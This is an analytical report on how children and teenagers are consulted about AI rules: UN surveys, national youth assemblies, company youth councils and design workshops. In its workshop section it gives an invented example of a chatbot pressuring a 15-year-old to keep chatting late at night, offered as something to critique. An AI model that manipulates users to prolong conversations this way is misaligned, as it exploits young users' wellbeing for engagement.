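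Some evidence suggests that the adults didn't simply add their own demands to the children's recommendations. 5Rights says in *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* that it led a campaign by more than 120 organisations and experts before the Dialogue, urging governments to require proof that AI systems likely to affect children are safe before they reach the market. The children's eight recommendations don't include that demand, although it would have been the obvious one for the adults to add. Many children would probably have supported it, as most of the European teenagers in Della Volpe and colleagues' survey did.

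### Whose answers they were

An average of 23 children answered in each country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the survey is not a reliable guide to what children in a single country, such as Kenya or Portugal, think. The margin for all 1,128 children would be about three points, but only if the organisers had chosen them at random from the world's children.

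The method section doesn't explain how the children heard of the survey. The report's web page, 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*, lists Save the Children International, Plan International and the Brazilian organisation Instituto Alana among the coordinators. Such organisations are in contact with many children, and many of the respondents probably came through them. If so, children who had already talked about their rights with an adult would be overrepresented.

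In UNICEF's household surveys in ten countries, 32% of internet-using children named false information as a worry about AI, compared with 68% in *Me & AI*. The comparison is rough, and differences in countries, ages and questions could explain much of the gap. Even so, the 68% figure is not a safe basis for telling governments that two-thirds of the world's children worry about fake information.

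Surveying more people doesn't necessarily make a consultation better. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* draws on a survey of nearly 54,000 children and young people in 184 countries. The survey ran on U-Report, a messaging service that young people choose to join, so its respondents were already in touch with UNICEF. It also mixed minors with young adults.

Combining age groups is also a problem in *Me & AI*. Its main results put 10-year-olds, who are too young for most chatbots, together with 17-year-olds, who may use one every day.

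### What a ticked box leaves out

To protect the children, the organisers used only multiple-choice questions. One respondent in ten turns to AI when feeling unsafe or scared, so a comment box would probably have collected some accounts of abuse or self-harm. Nobody could have followed these up, because the survey was anonymous. It directed children to local helplines instead. Leaving out comments was reasonable, but it means the survey can't show what children meant by their answers.

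The red line against AI pretending to be someone else covers both a chatbot that plays Marie Curie in a science lesson and a program that clones a mother's voice to ask her son for money. Most of the 52% presumably had something like the second case in mind, but a company would have to ask them before it could write a rule from their answer.

UNICEF held open-ended sessions with 209 children in seven countries about their best interests online. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that AI came up in every country, although it was not a set topic. Because the children raised it themselves, this is better evidence that AI matters to them than any answer to a question about AI. *Seeing Tomorrow* (Baghdasaryan, 2026) describes the futures the children built from Lego, clay and pipe cleaners, in which robots were part of everyday routines.

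The children also drew distinctions that a list of options would have hidden. An American aged 14 to 17 thought it was a problem to use AI to make a picture of someone doing something illegal, but not if the picture was just embarrassing. Other teenagers would disagree, and a group could usefully discuss it, but *Me & AI* would have given both sides the same box to tick. Some children in the UNICEF sessions were happy to edit their own videos with AI and objected only when somebody else edited those videos without asking.

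Privacy raised a similar complication. A Malaysian teenager said ChatGPT could help when you didn't know something, but that "in the long-run they steal our data". The teenager apparently wanted the help but resented the data collection. Özkul and Vosloo conclude that children shouldn't have to trade privacy for learning, which is more useful guidance for a designer than a ban on collecting any personal information. Another American suggested that AI could check posts before they went online and warn the user about a bad one, an idea an adult writing a questionnaire would have been unlikely to think of.

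Some of the children were wrong about how chatbots work. One from Sierra Leone, aged 10 to 13, said you could give ChatGPT confidential information and it wouldn't tell anyone. Companies store conversations, and their staff can read some of them. A Ugandan teenager said most of them normally trusted ChatGPT's answers. Another child in Sierra Leone asked for "100% accuracy on AI platforms", which no developer can supply.

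False beliefs like these make survey results harder to interpret. In *Me & AI*, 65% of children did not choose the use of their private information as a main worry. Some of them may know how companies handle data and not mind. Others may think, like the child in Sierra Leone, that the chatbot keeps secrets. The percentages don't show how many children were giving an opinion about privacy and how many were mistaken about the facts.

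These mistakes aren't a reason to stop consulting children, since many adults believe the same things about chatbots. For people writing rules, the belief about secrets is one of the most useful findings in either consultation because it suggests a specific protection. When a child starts to confide something, the chatbot could explain who might be able to read it. But adults can't treat a child's approval of a privacy rule as informed until somebody has explained the facts.

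Özkul and Vosloo give quotations without counts, so readers can't tell whether one child in 50 or one in two thinks ChatGPT keeps secrets. The two methods would work better in sequence. Open sessions could bring up the beliefs and distinctions, and a survey could then measure how common they are.

UNICEF also needed people to interpret what the children had said. It showed early findings to 23 adult experts and asked for recommendations (Baghdasaryan, Sivaneson and Vosloo, 2025, *What's in a child's best interests online?*). Separately, adolescents and young adults worked on possible futures and produced UNICEF's roadmap, *From Children's Voices to Action*, which reports frustration with the "illusion of control" that online services give their users. In both UNICEF's project and *Me & AI*, a small group of more experienced young people spoke for a larger group of children. That may be unavoidable,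 but it makes the choice of the small group very important.

The UN has consulted adolescents about AI since at least 2020. UNICEF's *Adolescent Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Report* covers workshops held that year with 245 adolescents in five countries, two years before ChatGPT was released. By 2026 the UN had gathered plenty of opinions about AI from children, but it had much less experience of including children in negotiations.

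### What the UN Dialogue did with the report

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* that it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The human rights session was on the second day, and the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* is an automatic transcript of it.

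Children were a major subject of that session. In a poll, the audience put the effect of AI on children among its top two human rights concerns, alongside accountability and the rule of law. Late in the session, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office, which helped organise *Me & AI*, told delegates about the survey. She said the children wanted AI shaped with them as well as for them, and invited everyone to a presentation on Thursday afternoon, two days after the Dialogue ended.

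Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI and directs the research centre that helped coordinate the survey, told the same session that children's voices must be heard, "even if not quite in this room today". So two of the people best placed to bring the children's findings into the session mentioned children's views, but the 13 who had developed the recommendations weren't on the panels.

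Adults did pass on some of what young people had told them. The Dutch minister for the digital economy, whose government consults UNICEF's youth panels, said many young people had problems online that felt too big for their parents or teachers and too small for the police. This points to a gap in services and fits the survey, in which 36% of children wanted it to be easier and safer to discuss bad experiences with AI. A member of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said children from all five UN regions had helped to shape a joint statement on AI by UN agencies.

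The Dialogue's outcomes are hard to trace to *Me & AI*. The published abstract of the co-chairs' summary, on the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, lists four areas where views were converging. The third is respect for human rights, "in particular protecting children from AI-related harms". The abstract doesn't mention children taking part in decisions, though an abstract of a two-day meeting leaves out a great deal.

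António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced an AI Child Safety Pledge and called for independent safety tests before AI systems reach children. 5Rights credits its own campaign for the governments' renewed commitments and cites only one result from the survey, that most children think AI should never be manipulative. In that account, the children's answers support a case adults had already made. This is a legitimate use of a survey, but it gives children little influence over what adults argue for.

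The clearest commitment on participation came from outside the formal summary, from a coalition on children's rights and AI that UNICEF and the governments of France and Spain launched on 7 July. Its members undertake to let children's perspectives inform AI governance (UNICEF, *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026). They will have an early chance to do so at the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. If children's recommendations reach delegates some weeks beforehand, and someone is assigned to answer them, the 13 would have a much better claim to have been heard.

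### Smaller groups with more time

National bodies, unlike a global questionnaire, can give young people time to learn about a subject and argue about it before they answer. Ireland has tried this twice on the subject of AI.

On 12 October 2022, two government departments held a National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence at Trinity College Dublin. The Government of Ireland's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* records 41 delegates aged 12 to 24 and 12 recommendations under four headings. The assembly covered the government's policy on AI, and the delegates could only make recommendations. According to the government's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022*, they gave these to Dara Calleary, the minister of state, so they did have an audience in Lundy's sense.

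The assembly had two weaknesses as a way of hearing minors. Ireland had published its national AI strategy the year before, so the delegates could influence how the government carried it out but not what it contained. The delegates also ranged in age from 12 to 24, so nobody can tell whether the minors agreed with a given recommendation.

The second attempt was more deliberative. The National Youth Council of Ireland (2026), an umbrella body for youth organisations, put 48 young people into six juries of about eight. Each jury took one major issue, received learning materials and expert advice, and reached its decisions collectively with a facilitator's help. The Council describes the juries as nationally representative, but a group of eight could match the country on only a few characteristics at once, such as sex and region.

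The results were more specific than those of *Me & AI*. The global recommendations left out the environment, but here young people wanted to keep Ireland's moratorium on new data centres until safeguards such as renewable power and sustainable water cooling were in place. They also asked for openness about how much energy and water the centres use. The Irish Examiner's *AI amplifies 'misinformation around dieting, mental health and politics', young people say* reports that they wanted national guidelines on AI in schools and specific regulation of AI companions, and that many thought their peers could easily get past existing age checks.

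A government could act on "keep the moratorium until these conditions are met" far more easily than on a percentage. The juries' time and materials probably explain much of the difference, but whoever chooses the experts for those materials can influence the verdict. Because the Council is not a ministry, its juries' recommendations could reach a minister only if the minister chose to read them, whereas a minister was waiting for the 2022 assembly's recommendations.

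Scotland's project took longer and involved younger children. Children's Parliament, a charity with no power to make law, worked with the Scottish AI Alliance and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, from 2022 to 2025. The charity's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* reports a total of 140 children aged 8 to 12 from six schools. Most were too young to have their own chatbot account, but AI could still affect them in classrooms, games and videos.

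The work had three stages (Children's Parliament, 2026). The children first learned about AI and their rights, then looked at AI in the real world and decided what needed to change, and finally helped to make some of those changes. The second stage produced 12 "Calls to Action" on fairness and bias, safety and security, AI in education, and learning about AI. The leaflet *Calls to Action* attributes them to about 100 children from four schools, so the remaining 40 or so presumably joined later.

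This order deals with false beliefs better than either of the UN consultations did. A nine-year-old who has spent a term learning what a chatbot does with information can say much better what the rule about secrets should be. But the children also become less typical of their age group. After three years of workshops, they could tell a government what children might want once they understood AI, but no longer what most children in Scotland currently thought.

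Children's Parliament says on its project reports page that the Calls to Action have already influenced policy and guidance across Scotland. This is the organiser's own assessment, and it has an interest in reporting success. However, the final report also has a section on what still needs to change, which makes it more credible than if it described only successes.

### Standing councils

One-off consultations often depend on existing youth bodies. The Reference Group for *Me & AI* came from two advisory boards, and the Irish assembly of 2022 combined sitting members of the country's National Youth Assembly with guests from youth organisations. This saves months of recruitment, and the members already know how meetings work. But the same few young people may advise on one subject after another and become more like officials than like the teenagers they represent.

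Some governments have youth councils specifically for technology. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has a Youth Council. New York's teen technology council dates from 2025 and California's from 2026. These councils have an advantage over a UN meeting because they belong to institutions that can act on a company's product, through a regulator's investigation or a state law.

As with OpenAI's teen council, how much a council can do with that advantage depends on whether its members see drafts early enough to change them and whether anyone has to respond to their advice.

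California's Senate Bill 243 became law before the state's teen council existed, so its members couldn't have commented on the original bill in that role. They could still tell the state whether the law's break reminders work, and the legislature could amend the law. A standing council is better for this kind of advice than an assembly that meets once, because its members can report on how a rule works after it has taken effect.

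### School rules

Schools ought to find it easiest to involve children in setting rules for AI. Their pupils are already in the building, they can change a rule within a term, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child specifically recommends giving pupils a say in school policies.

School districts made the largest recent decisions. *Education Week* reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned students in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. It isn't clear whether either district consulted students first. This matters more in Los Angeles, where the rule covers 17-year-olds. Under the principle of evolving capacities, they have the strongest claim to a say, and some will soon need to use AI at university or work. New York's ban excludes high schools, so most of the students it affects are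 under 14.

Students might not have opposed the restrictions. A third of the young Americans in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey disapproved of using AI for assignments, and some children in the international consultations were harsher than many teachers. A Brazilian teenager spoke to UNICEF about pupils who get a chatbot to write their essays and asked, "Did you learn to write?" Savera, a member of the *Me & AI* group from New Zealand, feared that AI would slowly reduce the habit of struggling through difficult thinking.

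They might instead have asked what the district planned to teach. In *Me & AI*, 58% of children wanted schools and other adults to teach them how to stay safe with AI, 51% how to use it well, and about 41% how to rely on it less. Only 4% wanted nothing. Members of the Reference Group said schools gave them very little guidance and left them to work it out alone. A district can ban chatbots in class and still teach students about them, but the ban doesn't provide those lessons, and students will go on using AI at home. If the district had asked students first, it might have announced the lessons along with the ban.

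Scotland has gone further in explaining how children's views inform a national school policy. The Scottish Government has prepared guidelines and "guardrails" for AI in schools, along with an assessment of their effect on children's rights and wellbeing. It has promised to publish the assessment and distribute it to children through every local authority. It will also send the assessment to organisations that represent children and to those it consulted, so that they can see how their views helped shape the final text.

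This is close to the feedback that the UN Committee asks for, and unusually, the government promised it in writing. In making that promise, the government took for granted that the views shaped the text, and a reader of the assessment would want to check whether they did. A 14-year-old would also need a version short and plain enough to read, and a council or school to pass it on. In this process, officials consult pupils but write the rules themselves. A school could go further by treating the national guidelines as a minimum and letting pupils and teachers draft the rest together, such as when a pupil may use a chatbot to plan an essay and how to say so when handing it in.

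## Youth advisory councils at technology companies

Several technology companies recruit teenagers to youth advisory councils that meet for a few months or a year. The format is older than today's chatbots. Microsoft started its Council for Digital Good in 2017 to hear from young people about online risks, and it chose 13 American teenagers for a later group in 2021, according to Microsoft's *Council for Digital Good*. Jacqueline Beauchere, who announced the 2021 group, now works at Snap, which makes Snapchat and has its own councils.

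Social media and gaming platforms have published the most detail about their youth councils. AI developers came to the idea later and have published less, so the platforms' experience is the best available guide to how a council for a chatbot might work.

### TikTok's council, step by step

TikTok's Youth Council first met in December 2023. TikTok convenes the council, but an online safety agency called Praesidio Safeguarding organises and leads its meetings, according to Alicia Blum-Ross, TikTok's head of youth safety by design. Engadget's *TikTok turns to teenage 'youth council'* reported that Praesidio also helped choose the members, and that TikTok says it pays all of them. A 15-year-old probably finds it easier to criticise a feature when its designer isn't chairing the meeting. But TikTok presumably pays Praesidio too, so the agency is less independent of TikTok than a regulator would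 be.

The first cohort of TikTok's Global Youth Council had 15 members. Blum-Ross gives their ages as 14 to 18, though TikTok's launch announcement (2024) put the youngest at 15. They came from nine countries: Brazil, France, Indonesia, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, the UK and the US. Most countries had only one or two members. An 18-year-old is an adult under the UN Convention, and by November 2025 TikTok (2025) was quoting a member aged 19, so the council includes adults as well as minors. TikTok's *Africa proudly represented on the Global Youth Council* (2024) names local partners such as Kenya's Mtoto News but doesn't explain whether they put members in touch with other teenagers.

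TikTok and the council members both contribute to the agenda. The members set priorities for 2024, including well-being and inclusion. TikTok brought its Youth Portal, a set of privacy and security resources it was already redesigning. Blum-Ross describes a mix of specific reviews and open questions about what young people want the company to solve. The reviews covered Family Pairing (a tool for parents), the screen-time feature, and the Teen Safety Center.

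All of these surround TikTok's main product, the feed of recommended videos. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young Peoples Mental Health* (2025) cites the organisation's 2023 research, in which TikTok recommended several videos within an hour that romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide. When Amnesty asked what had changed since, TikTok listed well-being measures, most of which it already had in 2023, and didn't acknowledge that the feed could draw users into a "rabbit hole".

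Amnesty International wasn't assessing TikTok's youth council, whose members may have discussed the feed in private. But TikTok hasn't listed the feed among the subjects it brought to them. A chatbot company could limit its council in the same way, by asking for views on break reminders but never on whether it should train the model to keep conversations going.

TikTok has published little about what it shows the members of its youth council. They review products and policies that TikTok has already decided to develop but has not yet released. At their second meeting, in February 2024, they asked what happens after a user reports something. They would have needed to know this to give useful advice on reporting, so their request suggests that TikTok should have briefed them better.

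Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, attended the second meeting of the company's Global Youth Council and took members' questions. TikTok announced the council the following month, while it was fighting a US bill that would force its parent company to sell the app or face a ban. Engadget pointed out that TikTok's critics often cited youth safety. The bill is unlikely to be why TikTok created the council, since it had announced the plan the previous summer, but the council was still useful to the company. In a document on the website of California's attorney general, TikTok lists the council among the outside bodies it consults on its rules.

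It is unclear what TikTok owes the members in return, apart from pay. It has promised to listen and has said it makes changes as a result, but it hasn't published a commitment to answer each recommendation or to explain the ones it rejects. When a company cites its council to a regulator, the regulator has good reason to ask for a list of the council's recommendations.

In terms of Lundy's model, TikTok's council members have space, because the meetings are regular and the company pays for their time. They probably have voice, thanks to the facilitators, though TikTok doesn't explain how it helps members who are shy or less fluent in the language of the meetings. They have a better audience than most youth bodies do. Their influence is harder to assess. TikTok says a member's project inspired its Time and Well-being space, but outsiders can't tell how many other ideas the company turned down,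 or why.

### Snap, Roblox and Discord

Snap has run councils in the United States, Europe and Australia. It described the first American group in *Concluding our Inaugural Council for Digital Well-Being Program* (2025) and introduced the first European one (Snap, 2025). Beauchere and van Koppen (2026) named the newest American members in *Meet Snap’s 2026 U.S. Council for Digital Well-Being*.

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, planned a five-month pilot council for up to 15 American teenagers (Roblox, 2024). Fourteen took part (Roblox, 2025), and a second group was larger (Roblox, 2026). The chat platform Discord recruited its first council in 2026. A profile on an EU website describes its plans (Better Internet for Kids, 2026). *How Your Teen's Voice Can Shape Tech for Good* (National PTA, 2026) also describes them. Discord's Kristelle Lavallee wrote that article, and Discord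 sponsored it on the website of National PTA, an American parents' and teachers' association.

| Council | Members | Term | Subjects the company names | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, first cohort | 15, aged 14–18, nine countries | Began December 2023 | Youth Portal, tools for parents, screen time | TikTok's summary of the members' priorities |
| Snap, US 2024 | 18 teenagers | One year | Reporting tools, a safety programme for families | A safety resource by each member |
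| Snap, Europe 2025 | 14, aged 13–16, ten countries | Began in 2025, with monthly calls | Parental tools, mental health, social norms | Snap's summary of early discussions |
| Snap, US 2026 | 19, aged 13–16 | One year from July 2026 | Reporting, social media bans, AI | None yet |
| Roblox, 2025 | 14, aged 14–17, US | March–July 2025 | Parental controls, avatars, community standards, safety tools | Mental health tips, public service announcements |
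| Roblox, 2026 | 20, aged 14–17, North America | October 2025–June 2026 | Accounts for younger users, chat tools | A youth guide to the platform's rules |
| Discord | 10–12 planned, aged 13–17, US | September 2026–May 2027 | Safety, well-being, product decisions | None yet |

The councils all give advice, and none of the companies mentions giving them a vote or having a duty to respond. Snap says its newest council members will "help inform our thinking". Discord makes the largest claim, that it is embedding teenagers' voices "directly into decision-making", but the role it describes is still consultation, since the council will inform features, policies and educational resources.

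The Roblox guide is the closest any of these councils has come to writing rules. Members of the 2026 group helped put the platform's Community Standards into plain language for younger users. Adults had already made the rules, but explaining a rule to a 10-year-old can reveal which parts make no sense. A company could use the same exercise to find and fix weak points in a chatbot's behaviour policy, if it were willing to change the policy as well as the guide.

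Several councils also expect their members to be advocates. Roblox's original plan described council members as "advocates for digital well-being and advisers on civility", and Snap was pleased that its first cohort had become better "ambassadors" for online safety. Ambassadors pass on the company's safety message, which is a different job from advising, because an adviser may have to tell the company that the message is bad.

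Snap's first cohort did some of both. Its members designed a final event in Washington, where they presented to officials and safety organisations. One group explained why safety announcements aimed at teenagers often fail, and thought they shouldn't sound as if adults had scripted them. Another group said that many teenagers don't report abuse because they fear that people will judge or disbelieve them. Advocacy is easier to publish than a private argument about an unreleased feature, so the public record may make these councils look more like publicity than they were.

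### What companies gain and where councils fall short

The companies' best argument for a council is regular contact. A product team can ask members what they meant and bring a second draft to the same teenagers a month later, which it can't do with survey respondents once the survey closes. One member of the 2026 Roblox council said that new staff came to every meeting to hear feedback, and that members then saw how it had affected the final launch. Roblox chose the quotation, but a one-off assembly can't offer the repeated contact it describes.

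Lavallee adds an example of what adults can miss. At an after-school programme where she volunteered, teenagers compared the totals on their phones' screen-time trackers. The trackers were meant to reduce phone use, but the teenagers cheered loudest for the highest total, and the winner received a bag of sweets. The school banned phones, which made a high total harder to reach. A designer would much rather hear about this from a dozen teenagers before the launch than after it, although a council might not have predicted it.

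To hear such things early, a company has to show members unreleased features, and it will usually want them to keep quiet about what they see. This confidentiality is partly a benefit, because without it the teenagers would see only what everyone else sees. But it may also prevent members from saying publicly that the company ignored their advice. None of the four companies sets out its confidentiality terms in its council announcement. A fair rule would let members discuss a feature freely once it is released, including any objections the company rejected, and would always let them talk to their parents.

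Selection is a weakness of these councils because the company, or a firm working for it, chooses who will criticise the company. Roblox asks for "young leaders" who care about digital well-being. Its next council will recruit in eight countries, including Brazil, Colombia and Peru, but applicants must speak proficient English and have a parent's consent. Discord accepts only Discord users, which excludes anyone who quit after a bad experience there, and it has told users that a parent must help with part of the application. Of the 19 newest American members of Snap's council, 11 are 16 years old and four live in New Jersey, which has under 3% of the country's population. They may all be excellent advisers, but they are not a representative sample of American teenagers.

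A company can also consult its council too late. Discord announced its council in February 2026, along with a plan to give all users worldwide teen-appropriate settings by default from early March. The settings filter content, restrict access to adult spaces and send messages from strangers to a separate inbox. Discord says it also works directly with teenagers in other ways, so some may have commented on the design. But the council's term didn't begin until September, six months after the rollout started, so its members can suggest fixes but had no chance as a council to argue for a different system.

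Building the council's meetings into the product schedule would be more useful than giving members a vote, since the company could easily outvote a dozen teenagers. A team then couldn't release a rule for minors until the council had seen a draft and received a written answer to its comments.

An outside convener can reduce a company's control over who is selected. In 2024, Meta worked with 14 Black and Latino school students in Los Angeles through the University of Southern California. *USC – IG Codesign Scholars program hopes to inspire the innovators of tomorrow* (Amobi, 2024) describes how Robin Stevens, a professor there, recruited the students through her own contacts in the city. Before they started, Stevens held meetings with Meta staff about the ethics of the project. No one from Meta attended the students' first few sessions, so they could practise criticising ideas before they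 had to criticise the company's. The programme was short and concerned social media, but an AI developer could use the same arrangement for a standing council.

### Youth councils at AI developers

The platforms' youth councils have mostly taken up AI as a general topic, which gives a company useful background but doesn't tell it how its own chatbot should answer a 14-year-old. TikTok's council discussed educational campaigns at its first meeting, and the company then planned one on misinformation and AI-generated content. Snap has put "the rapid rise of AI" on the agenda of its 2026 American council. Snapchat has had a chatbot, My AI, since 2023, but Snap hasn't said that any of its councils reviewed it. Roblox and Discord haven't named AI among their councils' subjects.

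Of the major developers' youth councils on AI, Microsoft's is the most clearly described. Microsoft announced its AI Futures Youth Council in November 2025 in *Uplifting and empowering young people for an AI future* (2025), saying it needed to centre young people's voices when thinking about responsible design. Applications closed in February 2026, according to *Building a safer digital future, together* (Microsoft, 2026). By September the council had members, and Jackson and Benn (2026) used their views in *Safe Participation Framework* to introduce Microsoft's approach to young people's safety online.

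Jackson and Benn, who are responsible for digital safety and privacy at Microsoft, report a "clear message" from the teenage members, who want to learn, create and prepare for a future with AI, and want privacy and safety along with the opportunity to take part. "They are right," the two executives add. The members may well believe this, and many other teenagers would agree, but it is also what a company that sells AI would hope to hear. In February, Microsoft had warned that young people could lose access to technology if the industry failed to make it safe. A recommendation that Microsoft found inconvenient would be more informative.

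OpenAI's teen AI council dates only from October 2026. Google reported involving young people earlier, though in less detail. In November 2024 it opened its Gemini chatbot to teenagers with school accounts. Google's *Expanding access to the Gemini app for teen students in education* (2024) mentions testing with "youth advisory panels" and consulting experts in child development. Unusually, young advisers apparently tried the chatbot itself before the company offered it to their age group. Google didn't report the panels' size, ages or findings.

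Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, adapted from a March 2026 speech, describes the company's later methods but doesn't mention the panels. It says Google's own specialists develop the safeguards "in continuous consultation with third-party child development experts". These safeguards stop Google's models from simulating romance with young users or claiming to be sentient. The panels may still exist, since a speech can't cover everything, but Google reports more than 350 internal adversarial exercises in 2025 and gives no figure for conversations with teenagers.

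Meta's use of the term "youth advisors" is confusing. Meta's *Our expert partners* lists a Safety Advisory Council, a co-design programme that includes teenagers, and a group called Meta Youth Advisors. Its *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes the Youth Advisors as one of its existing groups of experts, but Amobi reports that Meta counted the Los Angeles students among the "youth advisors" it had consulted about Instagram's teen accounts. Meta doesn't list a standing council of teenagers for its AI products, though a parent could reasonably read "Youth Advisors" as a council of young people.

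Anthropic and Character.AI don't appear to have announced youth councils. Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*, although other companies can build on its models and choose their own users. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, stopped open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, as the Australian regulator eSafety notes. Teenagers can still use Character.AI to make videos and stories.

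### Adults who advise on teenagers' behalf

AI companies have told the public much more about the adults who advise them on young users than about their young advisers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names specialists in mental health, child development and human-computer interaction. The council checks in regularly with OpenAI and holds recurring meetings on subjects such as how the AI should behave in sensitive situations.

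OpenAI had informally consulted many of the experts before it created the council. Individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their feedback also shaped the tone of those messages, which were meant to feel caring and respectful to both teenagers and their families. OpenAI therefore involved the experts early and can point to what they changed, but it has yet to do the same with a group of teenagers.

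The experts who advise OpenAI don't have a vote either. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company writes. Companies treat professors in much the same way as teenagers, so the lack of a vote on youth councils isn't simply a judgement about maturity. But a 15-year-old who leaves a youth council has much less power to embarrass the company than a professor who resigns in protest, because the professor has a career and a reputation to fall back on and will probably get calls from reporters.

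Meta's AI Wellbeing Expert Council is even closer in design to a youth council. Company staff meet regularly with its members, update them on the AI features Meta is building for teenagers, and collect feedback for the policy and product teams. The members come from Meta's existing expert groups, along with new specialists in responsible AI.

One of the first features they worked on lets parents who supervise a teenager's account see which topics, including mental and physical health, the teenager raised with Meta's assistant in the past week. Meta says it will keep listening to feedback from parents and experts. It doesn't mention asking teenagers, who might have views on whether their parents should see "mental health" listed after a single question.

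Companies have also convened larger groups when the members are adults. Roblox's Global Parent Council, which meets every quarter, has 80 parents and caregivers from 32 countries, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches Global Parent Council to strengthen family engagement*. It is four times the size of Roblox's 2026 teen council. YouTube, which Google owns, has a panel of 13 specialists that dates from 2018, according to YouTube's *Youth and Families Advisory Committee*. "Youth" in that title refers to the committee's subject, not its members.

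The same experts can advise several companies. The research director of the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital sits on OpenAI's council. Roblox held workshops with the lab before starting its teen council, and TikTok credits the lab's advice for part of its well-being features. Such a lab can pass on lessons from one company to another, which separate youth councils rarely can. But if its researchers misunderstand what teenagers want, the mistake may affect several products.

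The Youth AI Safety Institute operates outside the technology companies. Common Sense Media launched it in May 2026 with a board of advisors that includes paediatricians, a former US education secretary and a former head of AI at Apple (Common Sense Media, 2026). Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations, which is important because Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the institute. The institute sets its own standards, tests products and publishes the results, and it plans to research young people's behaviour. It is more independent than a company council, but it gives minors no more say because none of the advisors named at launch is a teenager.

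The parental alerts show what each kind of body can contribute. OpenAI's experts worked on how the messages should sound. A year later, Common Sense Media tested the product and found that it didn't alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide, as Chatterjee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* for the American broadcaster NPR. Outside testers were the right people to find that failure. OpenAI's teen council would be a sensible place to ask whether teenagers who know about the alerts stop confiding in the chatbot.

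## Design workshops with children and teenagers

A member of a youth council might tell a company that its alert to parents sounds like a threat. In a design workshop, the same teenager would write a new alert, test it with other teenagers and revise it. People who write or draw a design have to make decisions they could skip when only giving an opinion, such as how much of a teenager's conversation with the AI the alert should reveal.

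Researchers who design technology with children often use cooperative inquiry, a method that grew out of Druin's work on children as design partners. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), a study in which children looked for reasoning errors in generative AI, lists four things the partnership depends on: trust between the adults and children, facilitators who make sure children's ideas get used, hands-on making, and discussion in which the children develop their ideas. Some research teams work with the same group of children for a long time. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes work with such a group on AI toys. The children already knew the adults and the techniques, so they didn't have to spend the sessions learning how to take part. But as in the Scottish school project, this experience makes the children less typical of their age group.

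### How a session runs

To illustrate the usual steps, suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot should say goodbye to a 15-year-old late at night.

The organisers begin with introductions and a briefing. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) describes a two-day workshop with adults in which the researchers went over safety guidelines before an activity with ChatGPT. They told participants to avoid illegal or harmful topics and to remember that the chatbot had no clinical training.

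The organisers then present a scenario about somebody else, so that nobody has to talk about their own life. In it, Sam, who is 15, has been chatting with a chatbot since eleven at night. At one in the morning Sam types "I should sleep", and the chatbot answers "Already? I was just starting to enjoy this." Each participant writes down a reaction before anyone speaks, to limit peer influence.

Next, the participants make something. They might rewrite the chatbot's reply, draw the conversation as a comic strip (a storyboard), or sketch a screen on paper. In the workshop for young adults of colour, participants wrote a wishlist, worked with a list of problematic chatbot behaviours, then made storyboards and rough prototypes. A student with design experience helped them draw up their ideas, sometimes with generative AI. This helps people who can't draw, though it may also make their ideas look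 more like existing apps.

In the example, one group changes the reply to "Night, Sam. Sleep well." Another wants the chatbot to ask whether Sam has someone to talk to tomorrow. A third wants it to switch off at one o'clock. The participants compare these ideas and sort them, perhaps into replies that are fine, doubtful or never acceptable.

Afterwards, the researchers go through the notes and drawings and give each item a short label, called a code, such as "makes leaving feel rude". They group related codes into themes, such as "pressure to stay", and usually have a colleague check the labels. Finally, they turn the themes into requirements. A good requirement specifies when it applies and what the system must do, so that somebody can check it: "When a user under 18 says they are leaving, the chatbot says goodbye in one sentence and asks no question." A requirement such as "Chatbots should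 respect teenagers' time" is too vague to test.

The requirement about one-sentence goodbyes already leaves out two of the three groups' ideas. Researchers have to make choices like this, usually after the participants have gone home.

### Rules that children write for chatbots

Some workshops let children write a chatbot's rules and see how it behaves. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues report on 115 American pupils who built 119 chatbots. Most were in second or third grade, 24 were aged 10 to 13, and 15 were aged 14 to 18. The pupils gave each chatbot a purpose, a personality and rules in plain language, and used sliders to set how confident, transparent, formal and assertive it should be. They then tested their chatbots, let classmates try them and revised them.

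Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots made by the 10- to 13-year-olds gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student, who had built both a science chatbot and a deliberately false one, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. The high-school students cared more about whether a chatbot admitted its limits, and they set transparency higher and confidence lower. The groups attended different programmes (a summer camp and an online course), so age may not explain the difference. Still, a company that asks 12-year-olds to design a "trustworthy" chatbot should check whether they mean one that tells the truth or one that behaves predictably.

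The chatbots often didn't do what their designers wanted. Ozturk and colleagues used an AI model to rate replies from 61 of them, covering 1,568 messages. The replies followed the designer's rules 62% of the time and served the chatbot's stated purpose only 45%. A chatbot may therefore not follow the rules a child writes for it in a workshop.

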